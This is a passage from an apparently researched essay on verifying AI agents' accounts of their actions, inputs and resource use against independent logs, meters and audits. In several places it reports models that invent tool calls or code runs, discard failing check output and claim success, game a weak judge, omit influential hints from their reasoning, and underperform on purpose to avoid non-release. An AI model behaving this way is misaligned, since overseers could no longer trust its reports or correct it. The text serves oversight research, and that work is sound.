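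Even the better method relies on a complete and correct log. For some claims, a program can avoid that problem by comparing the agent's account with a separately recorded list of actions, without needing a model to judge them.

### Reconciling an account with intercepted actions

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe such a program for agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. The agent writes a structured record of each step. It states why it is taking the step (the intent), lists its tool calls, and then states what it concluded from the result (the observation) and what it will do next (the inference). Meanwhile, three interceptors make their own records:

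- A wrapper around each tool server logs every request that the agent sends and every response it gets.
- A hook in the command shell logs each command, with its arguments and the time, before the command runs.
- A background process logs every file that appears, changes or disappears in the agent's working directories.

The agent can read these logs but not change them. After the session, the reconciler compares them with the agent's record. It first looks for entries that appear in only one of the two. An entry that only the agent recorded may be a fabricated action, and an entry that only an interceptor recorded is an action the agent left out. For actions that appear in both, the reconciler checks that the tool or command names match, and then that the inputs match. Comparing the inputs would catch an agent that reported searching in the Montreal region but sent a request for Ashburn.

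Finally, the reconciler gives the session a fidelity score between 0 and 1 and records the score itself, so the agent doesn't grade its own work. The score combines how much of the logged activity the agent reported, how often the tool names match, and the rates of fabricated and hidden calls.

Suppose the agent lists 10 calls, the interceptors logged 12, and nine appear in both. One of the agent's 10 calls (10%) is unsupported, and it left out three of the 12 real ones (25%). Vispute and Kadam name the components but give no formula for combining them. An operator would do better to check them separately, because inventing a call is usually more serious than omitting one.

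The interceptors also have gaps. The shell hook records commands given to the shell, so if a Python script starts another program directly, the hook logs only the script. Kernel-level monitoring would record both. The interceptors show what the agent sent and received, but not whether a remote system did what it reported doing.

The greater limitation is that nothing verifies the agent's intent, observation or inference. In the paper's main example, an agent investigates a database that customers can't reach. It finds that one of three servers is not accepting connections, and eventually concludes that the server ran out of memory. The interceptors could confirm that the agent ran the connection check and what the check returned, but not the agent's stated reason for running it or that memory was the cause. The logs would be identical whether the agent ran the check because it was working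 through a list or because it recognised an error code.

A few statements of intent can be tested indirectly. If an agent says it ruled out a problem with internet addresses but the logs contain no address lookup, its account is doubtful. Vispute and Kadam plan to measure how consistent such statements are with the logs and to have experts rate a sample of 50 steps. They report no fidelity scores from real investigations, so how well the reconciler works in practice is still unknown.

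### Agents that check their own work

Operators could also have the agent check the outside world before it reports. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested this with agents that design three-dimensional objects. Agents working in a single attempt claimed to be done in 153 of 156 runs, and 64% of those claims were correct. In 22 runs, the result looked like a proper object but failed at least one task requirement. When the agents had to measure the object before claiming to be done, such failures fell to 5, and 96% of the claims were correct.

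Dimensions are easy to measure, but on many tasks the agent has to work out what to test. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands, on tasks such as writing a script that waits for a database to start. For each run, the researchers found the first point where the agent had a complete solution, repeated its commands up to that point on a fresh system, and ran the task's official test there. This showed whether the solution was correct before the agent checked it, so they could compare the official result with the agent's own.

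The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs. When a check indicated an error, there was one 93% of the time. But the checks detected only 61% of the wrong solutions, and when they found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time. The agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected.

A pass is weak evidence here partly because most first solutions were wrong. The averages are roughly what one would expect if 31 of every 100 first solutions were right:

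| | Agent finds an error | Agent finds no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Wrong solutions | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| All solutions | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Of the 55 solutions that passed the agent's check, 28 were right. The check still had some value, since passing it raised the probability that a solution was right from 31% to 51%. Checking and repairing together were more useful, as the agents' final solutions were right 25 percentage points more often than their first ones.

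An agent that misunderstood its task will probably also test for the wrong thing, so its test can be wrong for the same reason as its solution. An agent can also discard the evidence from a check. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a tool for finding faults in code but kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." The line showed that the tool had run, but a later check found a formatting error.

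Luo and colleagues had a smaller model produce a solution and a stronger model take over to check and repair it, then trained the smaller model on the stronger model's part. This raised the success rate of a model with 27 billion parameters from 46% to 63%, compared with 55% when it was trained on the stronger model's complete runs. These figures measure success at the tasks, not the accuracy of the agents' reports.

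### Claims of actions that were impossible

Some claims can be checked without a record of the run, because the system had no means of doing what it claimed. In April 2025 the research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an OpenAI model that often claimed to have run Python programs, although it had no tool for running code in the tests. When asked for a large prime number, it gave a number that was not prime and described the tests it had supposedly carried out. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on its own laptop. When users challenged such claims, the model often defended them with more invented details.

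An agent's configuration can rule out an action the agent reports, but can't prove that the agent took it. A list of the model's tools was enough to show that it hadn't taken the actions it claimed.

One possible explanation Transluce gave is that the model could no longer read its reasoning from earlier in the conversation. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, it would have had no record to consult and so would have produced a plausible account. The finding concerns an early version of a 2025 model, so it doesn't show how often current models do this.

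*Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* reports similar behaviour in a small test of five models. When asked for Apple's share price with no tools available, Qwen3 32B reasoned that it had a price tool and then gave an exact figure. The paper concludes that Qwen3 failed and the Llama models passed. But Llama 4 Scout made false claims about tools as often as Qwen3, at 16.7%. Each condition had only 6 to 14 trials, so that rate may represent two false claims.

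### Training a model to confess

Developers may be able to make the reports themselves more honest. Ordinary training rewards an answer for many qualities, and a model may learn to hide a failure because hiding it scores better. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After answering, the model is prompted to write a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation never lowers the reward for the original answer.

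OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of runs. Because this is a share of all runs, the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

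A confession that reports no violation can still be useful evidence. In the 40% case, and if the model never confesses falsely, the probability of a violation after a clean confession is

4.4 / (4.4 + 60) ≈ 7%

which is much lower than the original 40%. The browser agents' claims of success would have left it unchanged.

In a further experiment, OpenAI tested whether the model would also learn to deceive the judge of its confessions. It used a weak judge for both answers and confessions, on writing tasks that required an exact number of words per sentence. The model learned to put the required number after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length, and the judge often accepted this. But its confessions became more accurate during training, and by the end it confessed in nearly all cases where it had not followed the instructions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited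 About Confessions*, suggest that honesty was the easier way to earn the reward. A model that has cheated can easily show how it did so, and a weak judge can confirm a specific admission more easily than it can find the fault on its own.

Their follow-up used an improved version of the training. When the model had broken an instruction, it became more likely to admit this instead of saying that it was unsure. When it had done nothing wrong, its confessions were mostly accurate even before training. The results got worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to score badly on purpose because a high score would stop its release. Most of the failures there were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid the consequence. The interceptors on an agent's tools could not have recorded that reason either.

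Confession training works best on violations that the model can recognise. OpenAI found that confessions usually failed because an instruction was ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Many false reports by agents seem to be of this kind. The agent repairing the database relied on its successful test, and many of the terminal agents' errors passed the agents' own checks. An honest confession from these agents would probably contain the same mistake.

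Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but not to problems nobody thought to ask about. The published error rates also come from tests where the researchers could establish what the model had done. Before relying on a model's confessions about booking flights, an operator would have to compare a sample of them with the airline's records, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changed.

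## Checking reports about inputs and resource use

Unlike a booking, which leaves an entry in the airline's database, reading a contract changes nothing outside the agent. An assistant that says it based its advice on a contract is claiming that the contract reached the model, that the model read it correctly, and that what it read affected the advice. A request log can show whether the contract arrived, and comparing the assistant's report with the contract shows whether the model read it correctly. Finding out whether the contract affected the advice takes an experiment.

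Reports of time, tokens and money used are easier to check in one respect, because somebody usually measures them. But the measurements often come from the company that bills for the use.

### What reached the model

A harness's log contains the text the harness sent. If the harness connects directly to the model's provider, a correct log is good evidence that the model received that text. But many users reach models through gateways, companies that resell access to several developers' models through one account. A gateway can shorten a long conversation before passing it on.

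Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten of these companies. They held the same 25-turn conversation with GPT-4o five times through each one. Early on, they gave the model an identity and told it one of the user's preferences. They changed the preference halfway, filled the other turns with unrelated topics, and checked the model's memory at turns 10, 24 and 25. GPT-4o passed all 15 checks on the developer's own service and 6 through one of the gateways.

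That gateway may have dropped part of the conversation, or it may have substituted a weaker model. We can't tell which from the memory test, because GPT-4o mini passed only 3 of the 10 late checks even on the developer's own service. A log from the provider would settle whether the text arrived, and the provider's count of input tokens would also help. If the harness sent 50,000 tokens and the provider processed 20,000, more than half of the text was lost on the way.

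### Whether the model read it correctly

Once the text has arrived, the user can compare the answer with the source. If the user asks for exact quotations, a program can search the contract for each one and flag any it doesn't find. This catches invented clauses but not misleading quotations. For example, an assistant could correctly quote "the tenant may leave at any time" and omit the exception in the next line.

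A correct answer doesn't prove that the model read the passage, either. A model may guess that a tenant has to give a month's notice because most contracts say so. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using details the model couldn't have known from elsewhere. They also changed the preference halfway, so a model that remembered only the beginning would give a wrong answer. A user could similarly add an unusual detail, such as a notice period of 47 days, to a test copy of the contract.

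### Whether it affected the answer

Suppose the assistant recommends moving out in May and gives the 47-day notice period as its reason. The user could change the period to 120 days in another copy and ask again. If the recommended date changes to match over several runs, the model is using the clause. If the date stays the same, it probably isn't, though the notice period might also appear in a covering letter that the user forgot to change. Either way, the experiment shows how the model behaves in new runs, and it may have behaved differently in the original run.

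In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used this method to test whether reasoning models mention hints that change their answers. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the problem, before it answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes that experiment and repeated it with the same six kinds of hint. Young's version had four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
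2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. A judge model checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's role.

The result is

acknowledgement rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

In Anthropic's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. A model that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

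Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. The models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that influenced them. The rate varied with the kind of hint and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference between models.

| What the hint said | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
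| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The lowest rate may be partly an artefact. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so if a model switched to the hinted option by chance, the study still counted the hint as the cause. The sixth kind of hint had no text and just moved the wrong option to first place. It changed 186 of 5,976 answers, or about 3%. If chance switches were that common, they would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row, and in those cases there was no influence for the model to acknowledge.

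DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost double Anthropic's figure, but this doesn't show that the model had become more open. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges used different standards, which can greatly affect the rate. For the professor hint, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3% under a second method, which accepted certain keywords and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. A chain of thought can mention the professor without identifying the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

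*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a hint might prompt a model to look again at an option and find a good argument for it. A chain of thought that gives only that argument is incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false report, but an incomplete account is still inadequate for someone who needs a full list of what influenced the answer, as a doctor or judge might.

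Most users read only the final answer, which omits the hint more often than the chain of thought does. By a rough keyword count, the chains of thought mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the answers 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an operator who stores the chain of thought has better evidence about which inputs the model used than one who stores only the answer.

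### Planting a thought

The hint experiment compares a model's account with a known change in its input. In October 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that instead used a known change inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method.

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", the experiment recorded the activations when someone asked the model about dust and subtracted the average for other words. It then added this pattern to the activations while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A trial succeeded only if the model said it noticed a thought, named the right concept, and noticed the thought before writing the word. Without that last condition, the model could have learned the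 answer by reading its own output.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. Lindsey also tested whether the injected patterns simply made the model say yes more often, and found no such effect on unrelated yes-or-no questions.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not run through the model's earlier output. The model must also have registered the state before putting it into words, though the experiments give only indirect evidence of this. The causal condition excludes reports that are accurate but don't depend on the state they describe. For example, a model can correctly say that it is a transformer, the usual design for language models,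 because it learned the sentence in training. Similarly, a satellite receiver whose output has frozen gives the right position as long as the ship doesn't move.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a conversation as if the model had given it as a reply. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident when asked about it. But when the researchers had also injected the pattern for "bread" before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. This shows that the model's report depended on its internal state, but also that the researchers could change that state to make the model claim it had intended a word they had written.

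A detection rate of 20% makes a "no" almost worthless. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, uses a prompt that tells the model to expect an injection in half of the trials. If Opus 4.1 had the same success rate there and answered no in all other trials, the probability of an injection after a "no" would be

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

which is barely below the original 50%. In one trial the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm, when the injected word was "ocean".

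A correct detection is much stronger evidence, at least in the laboratory. But the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3% even if 100 trials produced no false alarms. If only one conversation in a hundred contained such a state, there could be up to 15 false alarms for every correct detection.

The model also did much worse when nobody explained the experiment to it. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and in 20% of trials without one. Only two of the answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

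### Why most internal states have no outside sensor

The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it. They lost this advantage when they injected random or reversed patterns, because nobody knew what those patterns meant. The model sometimes detected these too, and named concepts such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", but the researchers could not tell whether it was right.

Ordinary reports about internal states have the same problem. If an agent says that it rejected a flight because the connection seemed risky, researchers have no planted pattern to compare this with. A ship's position is easier to check because radio, sound and a steel wire can all measure it independently of the controller. An impression of risk exists, if at all, only in the model's computation. Researchers can read the activations, but they first have to establish which pattern corresponds to an impression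 of risk. They could start from a sentence about dust to find the pattern for "dust", but they may not know what a correct example of an agent's reason for choosing one flight over another would look like.

Some internal states have measurable consequences. If a model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 90 of them should be right. Counting the correct answers shows whether the model's confidence reports are reliable overall, but not whether it was actually 90% sure of a particular answer. To check a stated reason, operators can change the relevant input and watch the output, as in the hint experiment. If an agent reports that it rejected a flight because the connection was too short, they could make the connection longer and see whether the agent still rejects the flight.

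### Models as timekeepers

For resource use, the user may have three figures for the same run: the model's estimate, the harness's count and the provider's meter. The model's estimate is usually the least reliable, because the model has the least information.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models on 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds. Before each task, the models estimated how long they would need. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The two smaller models' estimates were too low and had no significant correlation with the real durations.

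The models' estimates were no better after they had finished the tasks. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. On longer tasks with tools, it erred in the other direction, reporting 30 seconds for runs of ten minutes. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the cause is not specific to them. A model can estimate roughly how long people take to write a program, but without a clock it can't determine how fast its own hardware is. Garikaparthi's example is 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a fast chip and 20 on a home computer. If the harness shows the model a clock, the model can report the right time, but only by repeating the harness's figure.

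Token use has a similar problem, with one extra complication. In most agents, each call to the model sends the whole conversation again, and the provider counts all of it as input. Suppose the first call contains 10,000 tokens and each later call adds 2,000. Ten calls use

10 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 190,000

input tokens, although the last call contains only 28,000. An agent that judged by the text in front of it would report about a seventh of the total. This may be one reason why the coding agents in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* underestimated their input tokens especially badly. Those agents could inspect the code before making an estimate, and two of the models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself.

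Newer models still misjudge how uncertain their estimates are. In *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), agents gave ranges that should have contained their actual token use 90% of the time but did so 52.7% of the time. Ranges from a separate statistical program, trained on records of earlier runs, contained it 82.0% of the time. On coding tasks with GPT-5.4, the program was only slightly more accurate than the agent before the task began, with an average error of 144,000 tokens against 152,000. As the run went on and both had data on its progress, the program's error fell to 80,000 tokens and the agent's to 126,000.

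Part of this uncertainty comes from real variation between runs, since two runs of the same task can differ in token use by a factor of 30. A DP-style prediction test on token counts would therefore need very wide limits and would catch only extreme errors.

### Who checks the provider's meter?

An operator can check an agent's reports of resource use against the provider's meter, which is external to the agent and usually a good measurement. If the operator also doubts the provider, the meter readings need checking too. A bank statement can't verify them, because it shows what the operator paid but not whether the charge was correct.

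The arithmetic of a bill is easy to check. Lin and colleagues computed

expected cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

where cached tokens are repeated input that the provider charges at a lower rate. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly the expected amount. One charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8%.

However, this calculation used the token counts that the gateways reported. One of the eight gateways with a correct bill reported about 365,000 output tokens for the test questions, while the developer's own service used 201,000. The answers may have been longer, or the count may have been wrong. A customer who had kept the answers could find out by counting their tokens, because all of GPT-4o's output is visible. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) offers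 a mathematical proof that a charge follows from the usage figures seen at the gateway, but it does not check the provider's internal counting either.

With reasoning models, the customer can't count most of the output. Providers often hide the chain of thought, partly to stop competitors from copying it, but still charge for it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every visible one in four OpenAI models. A customer who counts the tokens in the visible answer has therefore checked only 2% to 4% of the billed output.

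A provider could inflate the hidden part by reporting tokens the model never generated, or by making the model generate useless ones. In the second case the count would be right, so even a perfect meter would detect no error. Sun and colleagues describe an opportunity and a motive for fraud, not proven cases. But a false count leaves no trace in the answer, as Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE*, so the absence of proven cases is weak reassurance.

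### Auditing tokens that nobody can see

An auditor could estimate the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. Sun and colleagues trained simple neural networks to do this, and at best 29% of the estimates were within 25% of the true number. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reports low errors with a more specialised method that adapts to the subject of the question. Because a model's token use varies so much between runs, an estimate is unlikely to prove that a single charge is wrong. Averaging estimates over thousands of requests might reveal a steady overcharge, provided the estimator is unbiased.

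Other methods need the provider's cooperation. *CoIn* (2025) lets customers check the number of hidden tokens without seeing the text, and its score should reveal filler. Guo and colleagues propose that an auditor send requests that look like ordinary customers' requests. The provider would then have to prove cryptographically that it ran the model it advertised and counted the tokens correctly.

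Such proofs are expensive, but a random sample is enough. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the proof exposes only one in a hundred of those. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of revealing the fraud, and the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of catching it is

log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

A large provider answers many millions of requests a day, so the audits would be a negligible share of its traffic. But the number of audits needed grows quickly as cheating becomes rarer. Detecting a provider that cheated on one request in a thousand would take about 300,000. The method also fails if the provider can recognise the auditor's requests and handle them honestly.

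Agents add another difficulty, because one task may involve dozens of calls that pass through a broker, a company that chooses a provider for each call. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud that can't be detected by checking receipts individually. Suppose an agent makes two calls, costing 40 and 10 cents. The broker submits the 40-cent receipt twice and omits the other. Both receipts on the bill are genuine and the addition is correct, but the customer pays 80 cents instead of 50.

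Their solution is to reconcile signed records. The harness and the broker both sign a record when a call passes between them, and so do the broker and the provider. An auditor then checks that every call the provider accepted matches exactly one receipt. The provider can send its signed records directly to the auditor, so the broker can't hide a call by leaving it off the bill. For the auditor to check the token count, the provider must supply a proof or run the model in protected hardware. In tests, the audit rejected all 1,600 manipulated bills, and signing the records took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request. The guarantee covers only calls for which somebody submits a record, so the auditor may never learn of a call that the broker and the provider both leave unreported.

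### What fits into a minute

Physical limits offer a cruder check that needs no cooperation. A language model normally generates a sequence one token after another, so its speed limits how much it can write. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) notes that a model that knew its own speed could work out how much time had passed from the number of tokens it had generated. An auditor can turn the calculation round:

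maximum tokens in one sequence = highest speed × elapsed time

At 100 tokens a second, a single sequence can reach about 6,000 tokens in 60 seconds. If the bill shows 20,000, something else must explain the difference.

The provider may have used parallel sampling, generating several sequences at once and returning the best. At this speed, it would have needed at least four. The count may include input tokens, which a model can process many at a time. The hardware may have been faster than the auditor thought, since some providers offer the same model at different speeds. Or the count may be wrong. The bound rules out the simplest explanation of the bill, but the auditor still has to find the correct one.

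Many false counts would also pass. If the model generated 2,000 tokens, the provider could report 6,000 without exceeding the limit. Waiting time loosens the limit further, because an auditor who can't separate it from generation has to treat the whole minute as generation time. When Lin and colleagues sent mathematics problems to GPT-4o on the developer's own service, response times ranged from under 3 seconds to about 122 seconds. A slow response may be due to a long chain of thought or to time spent in a queue.

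### Chip-hours and electricity

Claims about computation have similar limits. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) proposes that researchers submit signed records of the computing behind their published results. If a paper reports training a model on a large dataset, the chips' activity should match that claim.

A chip can carry out only so many operations per second, so

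maximum operations = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second

Suppose a laboratory says that it trained a model with 10²¹ operations on eight chips in one day, and that each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. Eight chips for 24 hours are 192 chip-hours, which allow at most

8 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁰

operations. The claim is about 45% too high. But many chips can work twice as fast with less precise numbers. If the laboratory used that mode, the limit doubles to 1.4 × 10²¹ and the contradiction disappears.

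The bound is even less useful against smaller exaggerations. Programs often run at less than half of a chip's peak speed because the processors have to wait for data. If this one ran at 30%, it did about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and the laboratory could claim three times that number and still be under the bound.

Electricity use can tighten the bound. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt at full speed, one kilowatt-hour is enough for at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Suppose the chips' meter shows 60 kilowatt-hours for the day, out of a possible 192. The chips then did at most about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a third of what the chip-hours allowed. This limit still needs a margin, because chips may use less energy per operation when they run more slowly.

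Power draw and chip-hours measure how hard the chips worked but don't show what they worked on. Keita and Homan acknowledge that someone could run a demanding but meaningless program and have it print the desired results, although that would cost nearly as much as doing the research. They also warn that a tampered operating system can report false chip activity. An electricity company's meter doesn't rely on the operating system, but it usually covers a whole building, including the cooling and other people's computers.

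Energy use is harder still to check for a single chatbot answer. Providers process many customers' requests on the same chips at the same time, so no meter records the energy that one request used. A figure for one answer is a share of the total and depends on how the provider divides idle time, cooling and electricity among its customers.

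## When the system produces the record it is checked against

When a provider calculates the energy used by its own answers, its customers have nothing else to compare the figure with. The argument's third premise excludes such cases because it requires that the checked system not produce the references. A system may produce a reference by writing it or, in ways that are harder to notice, by supplying the reference's data or setting its zero point.

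### Writing a reference, feeding it and setting its zero

On a ship, the controller writes the vessel model, which can be wrong while the instruments are right. This seems to have happened on the vessel whose controller raised prediction alarms for all its references within seconds. According to IMCA, the readings differed from the prediction by more than the 5 m limit, so the controller rejected every reference. The software had a known weakness when several waves in a row moved the ship quickly, and a newer version handled the model's error better. The AI equivalent of the vessel model is a log or confirmation file that the agent or its harness wrote.

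A separate instrument may still depend on the system for data. An inertial navigation system, for example, soon becomes inaccurate on its own. IMCA explains that offshore, it usually gets regular updates from other position references. If those updates come from a satellite receiver that drifts slowly, the inertial position may drift too, much as one of the estimates did in Rogne's simulation. IMO's rules for class 3 vessels address a related danger. If the backup control system shares sensors with the main system, a failure in the main system must not corrupt the signals to the backup. Similarly, a company might have a separate dashboard of completed bookings that takes its figures from its AI agents' logs. The dashboard will then include any booking the agents logged by mistake.

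A reference can also measure correctly from a zero point that the system chose. Many software tests compare a program's output with a saved copy of the correct output. A coding agent told to make the tests pass could replace that copy with the program's current output. The tests would then pass and would still detect later changes, but they would miss any errors already in the saved output.

### How recalibration hid the vessel's movement

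The 2023 diving case, in which the vessel moved 37 m, shows how resetting a zero point can hide an error. The vessel had two working satellite receivers and two faulty acoustic references, all weighted equally. IMCA's *Position reference problems again! The dangers of recalibrating* (2023) appears to describe the same event but gives the movement as 40 m. The water was only about 25 m deep, and the seabed transponders were about three times that distance away horizontally. Reflections and conditions in the water spoiled the acoustic readings.

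A DP controller works in its own coordinates, and the first reference that the crew enables fixes their origin. The controller places each later reference in relation to that origin. When the crew deselected a satellite receiver and enabled it again a few seconds later, the controller gave it a new starting point based on the current median position. In effect, it added an offset to the receiver's readings:

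offset = controller's estimate − receiver's own reading

The receiver therefore agreed with the controller from that moment, whether or not the controller was right.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Positive numbers are metres east of the correct position, and the controller uses the median as its estimate.

| Step | True position | Satellite 1 | Satellite 2 | Both acoustics | Estimate |
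|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acoustic readings drift 4 m east, and the controller moves the ship west | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| The crew deselects satellite 1 | −2 | off | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| The crew enables it again | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| The controller moves the ship west until the estimate is zero | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| The crew recalibrates satellite 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the last step, satellite 2 is the only reference with the right position, but it looks like the faulty one. After the last step, all four references agree and no median test would reject any of them, but the ship is 4 m west of where it should be. Each time the acoustic readings drifted another 4 m and the crew repeated the procedure, the ship would move another 4 m, for a total of 36 m after nine rounds.

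On the real vessel, the crew recalibrated all four references over about 40 minutes. IMCA describes the effect as walking the vessel away from its original set point. The satellite receivers could still measure any later movement, but recalibrating them removed the disagreement that would have revealed the earlier movement. IMCA notes that recalibrating a reference also deletes its past track from the operator's screen.

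IMCA advises crews not to recalibrate while references are drifting apart and nobody knows which are wrong. It has received many reports of events involving recalibration, and says the task is one of those that DP operators most often misunderstand. The vessel also had two taut wires that the crew wasn't using. A wire lowered before the drift began would have provided an independent record of the correct position. One lowered halfway through the drift would have been less useful, because the controller would have calculated the weight's position from its own wrong estimate.

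### Why a log cannot show that nothing is missing

AI systems most often violate the premise by writing their own records. Zhao and colleagues, who devised the case of the March emails, prove how little such records can establish. They treat an agent and its operators as one audited party, which keeps its own log, signed or unsigned. They assume that this party may leave actions out of the log but never invents them. They also assume that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't change those records. Finally, they assume that if an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

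An auditor applies a decision rule to these records. The rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. The central result is a lemma that a sound rule must return "undecidable" whenever two possible histories would leave the same records but the claim is true in only one of them. Because the records are the same, the rule must return the same verdict for both histories, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of them.

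Suppose the policy requires a grant for every email, and the agent's log lists two emails, each sent with a grant. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have also sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the log can't tell which happened.

Three corollaries apply the lemma to particular kinds of evidence:

- **Coverage:** If an agent could always break the policy once more without changing the independent records, no sound rule can declare the claim supported.
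- **Authorization:** If a person must approve each action and its details, such as the recipient of an email, the independent records have to show that approval. An agent's own note that somebody clicked "confirm" is not enough.
- **Signatures:** Signing the log doesn't help with missing coverage, because leaving an action out changes none of the signed entries.

A claim that every action was authorized is easier to disprove than to confirm. If the records show even one action that no grant on a complete, independent list covers, the claim is false, whatever the records leave out. The March email tx-23 was such an action.

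The corollaries hold even if agents can invent actions, because more histories then fit the same log, which makes a claim harder to support. But the assumption that agents never invent actions matters for contradicting a claim. Without it, an auditor who has only the agent's word that an action took place can't be sure there was an action that needed a grant.

The lemma concerns certainty, and a log that the agent wrote may still be useful evidence. Suppose that 5% of agents break a policy in a given month, and that an agent that does so leaves the breach out of its log half the time. If a log shows no breach, the probability of one falls to

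0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

If such agents always leave the breach out, the probability stays at 5%. Signing the log changes neither figure.

The results give conditions that evidence must meet to support a claim, but meeting them may not be enough. For example, a gateway must also be impossible for any email to bypass.

### An unaltered log and a complete one

A hash chain is a common way to protect a log. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, unless an outside party had kept a copy of one of them. Checking the log against that copy can show whether the entries it covers have changed since the outside party received it.

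Auditors also want to know whether the recorded events happened, which they call occurrence, and whether every event is in the record, which they call completeness. A hash chain establishes neither, because it protects a false entry just as well as a true one and contains no trace of an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a logging system that adds encryption and publishes hashes on a blockchain. The system guarantees the integrity of the events that reach the recorder, but the paper expressly excludes completeness from the system's goals.

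Protecting logs against changes is still worthwhile. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool could overwrite. It recommends that only the harness, the software running the agent, should be able to write to the log, and that the storage should be append-only or reveal tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks companies that deploy agents to protect logs and make tampering detectable. These measures prevent or reveal changes by other programs, but the harness could still write a false or incomplete log.

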